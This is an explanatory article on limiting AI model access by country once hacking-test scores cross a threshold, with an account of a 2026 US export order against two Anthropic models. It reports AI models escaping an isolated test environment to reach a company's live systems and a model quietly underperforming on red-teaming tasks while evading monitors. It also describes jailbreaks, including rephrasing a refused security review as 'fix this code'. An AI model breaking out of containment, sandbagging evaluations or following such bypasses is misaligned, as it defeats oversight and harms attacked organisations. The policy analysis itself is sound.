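# Limiting access to AI models by country when their hacking ability crosses a threshold

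## What it means to limit access to an AI model by country

Limiting access to an AI model by country means refusing to serve people or organisations, or requiring a licence before serving them, because of their nationality, where they live, where they connect from or who owns them. In 2026, American models became good enough at breaking into computer systems that the United States government began to intervene in who could use them. In June it barred foreign nationals from two models made by the company Anthropic, which then switched both off worldwide for 18 days. Other governments could do the same if a leading developer worked in their country. For now that means China. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes China and the United States as the two "producer states" of the most capable AI.

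A narrower proposal would make a model unavailable in certain countries only if it scored high enough on tests of hacking ability.

### Using a model and holding it

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of learned numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most users have neither, so they send requests over the internet to the provider's servers, from a chat window or their own program. This is called API access, after the application programming interface that carries the requests. A model is closed-weight if its developer keeps the weights private, and open-weight if the developer posts them for anyone to download.

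There are gradations between the two, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the main line at the public release of the weights, after which the developer can no longer tighten filters, watch how people use the model, cut off an account or shut the service down. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Download sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but nobody can delete the copies on other people's machines.

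A country limit makes sense only for hosted, closed-weight models, because their provider controls who can use them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental malicious software that contacts an AI service while it runs, to generate code that antivirus programs will miss. The provider can disable that function by suspending the attacker's account, but it could not do so if the attacker were running an open-weight model on a private server.

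Withdrawing access to a model stops users from getting new answers, but they keep the ones they already have, so an attack program that the model wrote last week still works.

### Hacking ability, safeguards and the other working parts

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and break into networks. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about. An attack usually has several stages, such as scouting a target, finding a way in, and stealing data or destroying systems. Models have moved from helping with single stages to carrying out most of an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the case that did most to show this, an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's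 own coding agent, through ordinary hosted access, for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

Defenders need the same ability, because they must find flaws to repair them, so no test of hacking skill can show whether a model will be used for attack or defense.

A provider's safeguards against harmful requests include training the model to refuse, automatically filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts over time. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. The operators of the 2025 campaign used a simple one, presenting their intrusions to the model as defensive security testing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock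 a wide range of abilities at once. The company suspects that no provider can currently prevent all narrow jailbreaks.

A provider uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which are common in banking, to establish who a customer is, who owns it and whether the provider may serve it. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. A party that collects enough answers before losing access, or through somebody else's account, may be able to train a model with some of the same abilities.

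Governments have used export controls, which are laws that restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders, usually by requiring a licence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the United States extended these controls to AI in steps. It restricted advanced chips bound for China from October 2022, the weights of the most advanced closed models in a January 2025 rule that the next administration soon rescinded, and the use of a running model in June 2026. Lawyers still dispute whether remote use counts as an export.

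### The proposal

Stated exactly, the proposal is a conditional:

> If a model scores at level X or higher on specified tests of offensive cyber capability, its provider must refuse API access to people and organisations from specified countries, or may serve them only under a licence.

The trigger is the test result that brings the limit into force. A working rule would have to specify, among other things, which tests to use, what level counts as crossing the threshold, which countries are on the list, and who does the measuring. It would also have to define which country a customer belongs to, since a Brazilian engineer who lives in Berlin and works for the German branch of a Singaporean firm could be assigned to Brazil, Germany or Singapore. It would also need a condition for lifting the limit, because a rare capability may become common within a year.

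Zhang describes the existing safety policies of the large AI companies as nested if-then commitments, in which crossing a lower threshold may restrict a model to verified users and crossing a higher one may keep it from the public altogether. Those policies mostly lack a rule about which downstream users may have the capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points to this gap and suggests that the existing thresholds and evaluations could also be used to sort users into tiers. A country limit would fill the gap by making access depend on geography.

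The "Critical" threshold that OpenAI applies to its own models is a real example of a level X. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets it if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had met the threshold. The company then strengthened safeguards for all users and at first opened advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers, but its announcement contains no rule about countries.

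Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on how the threshold is defined and who tests the model. The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A rule that limited access once a model succeeded against hardened targets might therefore have applied under OpenAI's assessment but not under Irregular's.

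The June 2026 order covered nationals of every foreign country, and the government published no score or other criteria for it. It therefore did not fit the proposal in this strict sense.

### Three policies that resemble it

A country limit is easily confused with other ways of keeping dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, and an argument for one of them often doesn't support the others.

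A developer or a government can withhold a model from the general public in every country. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, which it first gave only to a fixed set of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own systems. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in a similar way in June, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the first users at around 20 companies, each approved by the government. Access depended on a decision about each organisation, so most Americans were shut out along with most foreigners.

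Filtering leaves the model open to everyone but blocks dangerous requests. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) explains that when Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, it routed requests touching on cybersecurity and a few other risky subjects to an older, weaker model. This approach treats a hospital's security team in Ohio the same as an intelligence service abroad, so it also hinders a good deal of honest defensive work.

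Chip restrictions limit who can train and run models on their own hardware. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported in November that the latest American rule limits chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. A government might well want to restrict both chips and access to models, because a user in a country without the chips can still send requests to a server in Virginia, and a user whom that server refuses can still run an open-weight model on chips bought earlier.

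Restrictions triggered by a model's test results do not have to be based on country. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes remedies that grow stronger with the severity of the finding, from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. Nationality does not affect which remedy applies. Anyone who favours a country limit has to show that it would add something to these remedies.

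### The case for it, in six premises

The case for limiting access by country starts with the weakness of safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that in tests, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A foreign intelligence service can make far more than ten. If safeguards can fail, the surest way to keep a capability from such a service is to deny it access to the model, and a country limit is meant to do that without affecting domestic users. American officials have reasoned similarly. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports the administration's view that a delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments could get the technology.

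Spelled out, the argument needs six premises.

1. **Tests can identify dangerous capability.** A score above X has to mean that the model would make real attacks easier, and a score below it that the model would not. Companies already stake costly decisions on such tests: OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of them.

2. **Country predicts risk well enough.** The listed countries must account for a large part of the danger, and their users must be more dangerous on average than those who keep access. The 2025 espionage campaign is the kind of case that supporters have in mind.

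3. **Providers can tell who their users are.** A rule about nationality or ownership is only as good as the checks behind it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, which is why an order about foreigners took the models away from Americans too. The premise supposes that, with notice, a provider could do better.

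4. **Excluded parties cannot soon get the same capability elsewhere.** The substitute might be an open-weight model, another country's hosted model or a distilled copy. The period before an equivalent arrives is the lead time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months.

5. **The delay is worth more than the harm to excluded defenders.** Hospitals, banks and government agencies in a listed country lose a tool for finding their own flaws. Against that stands whatever defenders elsewhere repair while attackers wait.

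6. **Exclusion does not speed up rival development enough to cancel the gain.** A country that loses access has a new reason to build its own models, or to buy from a competitor. Writers in Lawfare dispute the broader assumption behind this premise, that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead.

The premises do not all have to hold in full, and a rough sum shows how much slack each has. Let *h* be the harm per month that attackers would do with the model if everyone had access. Let *s* be the share of that harm that comes from the listed countries, *e* the fraction of that share that identity checks prevent, and *T* the lead time in months. The limit then averts harm of about *h × s × e × T*. On the other side are *d*, the monthly loss to excluded defenders, and *R*, the one-off damage from any rival programme that exclusion sets going. If the government lifts the limit when the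 lead time runs out, the limit pays when

*h × s × e > d + R/T*

The terms on the left multiply, so partial failures compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the listed countries account for 60 per cent of the harm and that checks stop half of it. The rule then averts 30 per cent, which may still be worth having. Premises 2, 3 and 4 can each weaken in this way without defeating the argument, which fails only if the value in one of them is near zero. Premise 3 still deserves some suspicion, because evasion is unlikely to be spread evenly across users. If checks stop nine users in ten, *e* could still be lower than 90 per cent, because it measures harm prevented rather than users refused, and the tenth user may work for an intelligence service.

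Lead time multiplies both the benefit of the limit and the loss to defenders, so a short lead does not by itself refute premise 5, provided the limit ends on time. A limit that outlasts its lead time brings further losses with no further benefit. A short lead does weaken premise 6, because fewer months of benefit are available to offset the damage from a rival programme. The calculation also leaves out a lasting benefit of the proposal, since flaws that defenders repair during the delay stay repaired afterwards.

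Premise 1 can fail in two ways. If the tests miss some dangerous models, the rule protects less often but still works when it is triggered. If they flag harmless models, *h* is close to zero and the excluded countries lose access for nothing. Premises 5 and 6 are comparisons that either hold or fail for a given rule, but a government can change the rule if they fail. For example, removing close allies from the list of excluded countries would greatly reduce the loss to defenders and might reduce *s* very little.

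## Which test result could trigger a limit

The case for country limits assumes, first, that tests can identify dangerous capability. Existing tests are good at ranking models but much worse at measuring what a model could do to a company that monitors its own network.

### How evaluators measure hacking ability

In the simplest tests, the model tries to break into one flawed program. In a capture-the-flag task, it must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, grades these tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them, from apprentice level (less than a year) to expert level (typically ten years or more).

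Exploit-writing benchmarks are closer to professional work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. In July 2026 the best closed-weight models achieved this on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

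These tests are easy to score and repeat, but they mostly measure one skill at a time. An intruder who has broken into one machine still has to collect passwords, find the valuable data and move through the rest of the network. A cyber range tests that whole sequence. Evaluators build a simulated network, give the model a starting point and a goal, and count how many steps it completes before its budget runs out.

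A third method converts scores into human working time. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* assigned each of the institute's narrower tasks the time that a human expert would need. The institute timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length models could manage had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models beat that trend.

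A legislator could easily understand a threshold in expert hours, but the existing tasks are too short to fully measure the strongest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The institute could calculate a time only by capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because success rates were too high without the cap.

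A model's score on a hacking test depends on how much the tester spends. If a rule sets a test and a passing mark but no spending cap, whoever runs the test can partly determine the result.

### What the ranges found in 2026

In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, reported on models' progress in a realistic simulated attack on a company. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack in eighteen months. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. The models did much worse in phases for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions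 without its source code), and when managing several processes at once. They were also noisy, so defenders could detect them fairly easily.

Claude Mythos Preview finished a range the following month. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack that runs from scouting a company network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing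 part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a factory or a power station.

The institute points out that The Last Ones was easier than a real network. It had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. This is a serious gap given the NCSC's finding about noise, because the test gives a stealthy intruder the same score as one that a security team would have quickly removed.

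The institute then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, so a model had to discover a way through that the builders did not know about.

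The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

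Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the test. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for and responding to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold, so the result is much better evidence about moving through a hardened network than about getting into one from outside. The next version of the range will test the two separately.

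Woodward and Rogoyski recount how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. One accident does not give a success rate, but it makes it hard to argue that these abilities exist only in simulations.

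The December result is about as clear a trigger as a test could provide. One model failed every time on a network that experts had tried to secure, while its successors succeeded every time. No test has yet shown whether the same models could get past an alert security team, so a limit that depended on that ability could not yet be triggered.

### How companies define their levels

OpenAI's "Critical" rating is the top tier for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. The tier describes what a model could do but sets no passing mark, so people have to judge from the test results whether the description fits. According to Thesis9, the British institute thinks its results support the rating, particularly the part of the description about new attacks on a hardened target.

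Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets does not necessarily contradict this, because "hardened" can mean different things. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices but had nobody on duty. A company can leave the term ambiguous in its own policy, but a government would have to define it before using it to justify cutting off a country's hospitals.

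The rating changes what OpenAI does, but the published measures do not depend on users' countries. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals only to approved security users, whom it admits through a programme called Daybreak and continues to monitor. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests. Anthropic likewise gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

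### Four choices in writing a trigger

A rule could be based on how capable a model is, or on how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. The two measures can give very different results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The first measure would rate both models as equally dangerous, even though whichever arrived second would add little to what attackers already had.

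A limit based on gain, meaning what a model adds to attackers' existing options, fits its purpose better, since refusing access to a model prevents little harm if attackers can do the same damage with another one. But under a carelessly written gain rule, the first company to cross the line would lose its foreign customers, while a rival that matched it a month later could avoid the limit by arguing that its model added nothing new. The rule can prevent this by leaving restricted models out of the comparison. A capability would then count as available only if excluded users could get it, for instance from an open-weight model.

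Evaluators also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards off or as the public receives it. The AI Security Institute tested models with the providers' cyber filters disabled to measure their maximum capability. That is sensible for tracking progress, but customers get the models with the filters on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

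A trigger that ignored safeguards would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identically, as the June order did, because they are the same underlying model. There is a case for this, since someone may soon find a way around the safeguards. A limit based only on tests of the model as served would lapse whenever the safeguards passed a test and return whenever someone got around them. The score with safeguards off changes more slowly and is the better way to identify models that need attention. The government should then decide what to do about each model based on how well its safeguards hold up.

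The threshold could be fixed, or it could move as models improve. Tests now go out of date within months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but only 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model would therefore pass a legal threshold of 50 per cent "on ExploitBench" on one version but not the other. A model beat another test, Zero Energy, the first time anyone used it, although its builders had expected the test to last much longer.

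Eventually, every new model will exceed a fixed threshold, including many no more capable than models anyone can download. A threshold that moves with the frontier, such as "the best model and anything close to it", avoids that problem but always restricts somebody, even in a year when the best model is not dangerous. One workable combination is to keep the description of the danger fixed, for example the unaided takeover of a hardened network, and have testers update the test often. The limit would expire once unrestricted models also pass the test.

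A limit also requires someone to run the tests and someone to act on the results, and they need not be the same people. At present OpenAI rates its own models, and outside testers check part of the work. According to Constantin, the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published its own Critical rating on 17 November, and the institute's findings appeared two weeks later. A limit that depended on the outside report would have taken effect after the model was already in use.

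In the United States, the natural choice to run the test is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has already examined Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they can run their own evaluations. Relying on one government would have a drawback, though, because the most demanding public cyber range belongs to a British body. An American limit on all foreigners would shut out that body's staff unless testing were exempt.

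The tester should report what a model did, and an official who answers to the public should decide whether to restrict access to it. Testers have no special knowledge of how much a foreign bank needs the model or how a foreign government will react.

### Jailbreak severity as a second trigger

A failure of a model's safeguards could also trigger a limit. This would require a way to measure how serious the failure is, and when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back at the end of June, it wrote that the industry had not agreed on one. Anthropic uses small AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers, and deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, a user can get past the filter and still obtain nothing dangerous, so a report of a jailbreak is not enough on its own.

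The company proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, and is drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first prompt scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
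- **Discoverability:** how easily somebody else could obtain the technique. One that is already widely known online scores high.

A tester can measure breadth and ease of weaponisation by trying the technique on many tasks and counting the failures. Discoverability and capability gain depend on the outside world. Discoverability jumps when someone posts the jailbreak, and capability gain falls when a freely available model catches up. The June proposal contains no numerical weights or cut-offs, so nobody can yet compute a score from it. A jailbreak that opened every offensive ability but took an expert three weeks to use might rank above or below one that was trivial to use but exposed a single known flaw.

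The company selling a model should not set the score that can shut it down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak behind the June order gave attackers almost nothing, since weaker models could do the same work. That may well be right, but two of the company's products were offline at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the answer.

A jailbreak, even a well-measured one, is usually a weak reason to limit access by country. The provider can often patch it, and until then it works as well for a criminal in Chicago as for an intelligence officer abroad. The provider would normally fix it or suspend the affected function for everyone. A country limit makes more sense when a very capable model has a broad, easily used jailbreak that the provider cannot quickly fix, and the government has particular reason to fear users in certain countries. A rule could apply only when a model scores high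 on hacking tests with its safeguards off and also has a severe, unpatched jailbreak. Requiring both would restrict fewer models than either condition alone, and each limit would end once the jailbreak was patched.

### How many attempts a threshold needs

Suppose a rule restricts any model that solves The Last Ones, a cyber range, more than half the time. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts when the AI Security Institute tested it. That score is above the threshold, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate, so the true rate could be half or less.

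The usual way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95 per cent confidence interval. Call the underlying success rate *p*, and assume that the attempts are independent. The lower end of the interval is the value of *p* at which six or more successes would be so lucky that they happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is the value at which six or fewer would be equally unlucky:

*P*(6 or more successes in 10) = 0.025 when *p* ≈ 0.26

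*P*(6 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025 when *p* ≈ 0.88

The interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the result does not establish whether the model's true success rate is above 50 per cent. A model that succeeded exactly half the time would get six or more successes in 38 per cent of such tests.

More attempts would narrow the interval. If the model kept succeeding 60 per cent of the time, evaluators would need slightly more than 100 attempts before the whole interval lay above 50 per cent. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 110 attempts would cost under $20,000, a small sum compared with the harm of wrongly cutting off a country. A few attempts are enough when nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. For example, 12 successes in 12 attempts give an interval from about 74 to 100 per cent.

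The rule still has to specify whether to restrict a model when the interval includes the threshold. If the government restricts a model only when the whole interval is above 50 per cent, a result of 6 in 10 does not trigger the limit. If it restricts a model whenever any part of the interval is above 50 per cent, 6 in 10 triggers the limit, and so does 3 in 10, whose interval reaches 65 per cent. A tester who can stop at any time can also stop when the count favours the result they want. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops once estimates are precise or stable enough. A legal test would need a similar stopping rule, written down before the first attempt.

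A 50 per cent success rate may not be the right threshold. A model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and an attacker who can choose among ten companies may need only one success. However, a failed attempt in a real attack may alert the defenders, and the test ranges leave out that risk.

### Errors, and reasons to cause them

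A false alarm happens when a model passes the test but would be little help in a real attack. The most likely cause is that the test has no defenders. Another possible cause is the head start in Zero Energy.

Misses have more causes, because many things can lower a score. A tester may give the model too little time or prompt it badly. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and Britain's AI Security Institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The test may also be broken. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that configuration errors sometimes led agents to believe wrongly that a task had no permitted solution. Models also change after testing. The institute first saw a model complete Cooling Tower when it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview,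 which kept the old name. A trigger that applied only to named releases would have missed that improvement.

A model may also score low because it isn't trying its best. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model underperformed on some safety research work without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so it evidently doesn't hold back on every hacking test. Still, a tester who sees a low score should check whether the model held back before clearing it.

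A trigger would also give companies a reason to want low scores, whereas many of their current incentives favor high ones. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements about the dangers of new models serve as marketing, in an industry that needs enormous investment. OpenAI gave its models the highest rating when that meant extra safeguards and vetting, but no automatic loss of foreign customers. If the rating closed off a dozen national markets, the company would have a strong financial reason to find that a model fell just below the threshold.

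A developer could keep a model's score below the threshold without falsifying anything. It could set a low token budget, run the model with a simple agent program, test an early version, or stop looking for better prompts once the score was well below the threshold. Each of these has innocent uses. The British institute uses a low token cap and a simple agent program so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that both understate what the models can do. An outsider who saw only the final score would have trouble telling whether the developer had made these choices to save money or to avoid a limit.

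Underreporting is harder to catch, because a company runs many internal tests that nobody else sees. A rule could require the company to hand over all its cyber results, including those from unfinished versions, and let a government tester repeat a sample of the tests with a generous budget. Penalties for concealment would have to exceed the revenue the company would lose in the excluded countries, which could be billions of dollars for a leading model. Keeping the limit short and narrow would also help, because a company is more likely to report a high score if it loses less by doing so.

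## The United States order of June 2026

The United States Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 is the only full-scale attempt so far to keep a leading AI model from people because of their nationality. It came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the department withdrew it on 30 June.

### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, and its classifiers sent risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks with its classifiers on, but the testers did not try to bypass them. Mythos 5 lacked the cyber classifiers and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

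Fable 5's safety therefore depended on how hard its filters were to beat. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for beating them, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thought it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks, so it began keeping all traffic to the two models for 30 days to spot attacks that got through.

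By then the government had doubts about who was using Mythos. Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations using the earlier Mythos Preview. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more members. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

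The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off the organisation, a global telecoms company, without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage for the United States, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

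### From a bug report to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and reported a way to bypass its safeguards. The most detailed outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

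In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi reproduces her account of the method. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, they turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker might do something similar with someone else's program, because comparing the repaired version with the original reveals where the weakness was. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

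According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Other reports differ on the date of the call, and the Financial Times reported that Jassy raised only general concerns.

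On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

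### The letter of 12 June

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without making a general rule. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States.

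Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign" covered organisations incorporated outside the United States and people who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. A French engineer in Boston could have kept her access under the letter if she had a green card, but not if she was on a temporary work visa. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access on the same terms.

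Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). One of the rules he cited concerns military intelligence services in countries including China and Russia, but he applied the requirement worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that combination unprecedented. A customer soon challenged the order in court.

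The letter listed two products rather than a level of ability, so it did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic had told customers that Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases, or somewhat stronger. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations in the programme kept using Mythos Preview. The network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they had kept it, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access. Some organisations therefore kept nearly all of the hacking ability the government was trying to contain. A rule based on a test score would have treated the two models alike if they scored alike.

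### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks were deadlocked. The administration refused Britain's request to exempt British nationals and companies. An official told the New York Post, in remarks that thezvi quotes, that exempting even a close ally would be "completely illogical".

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, in which he dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. A source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) said the list included more than 100 American companies and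 institutions.

For a few days, selected companies could use the version without cyber safeguards, while nobody could use the version with them. This makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who the user is. The letter also replaced nationality with membership of an approved organisation as the practical test for access. An Indian engineer at a listed company could now use Mythos 5, but an American at an unlisted company could not.

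On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a controlled technology ends up with someone who should not have it. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

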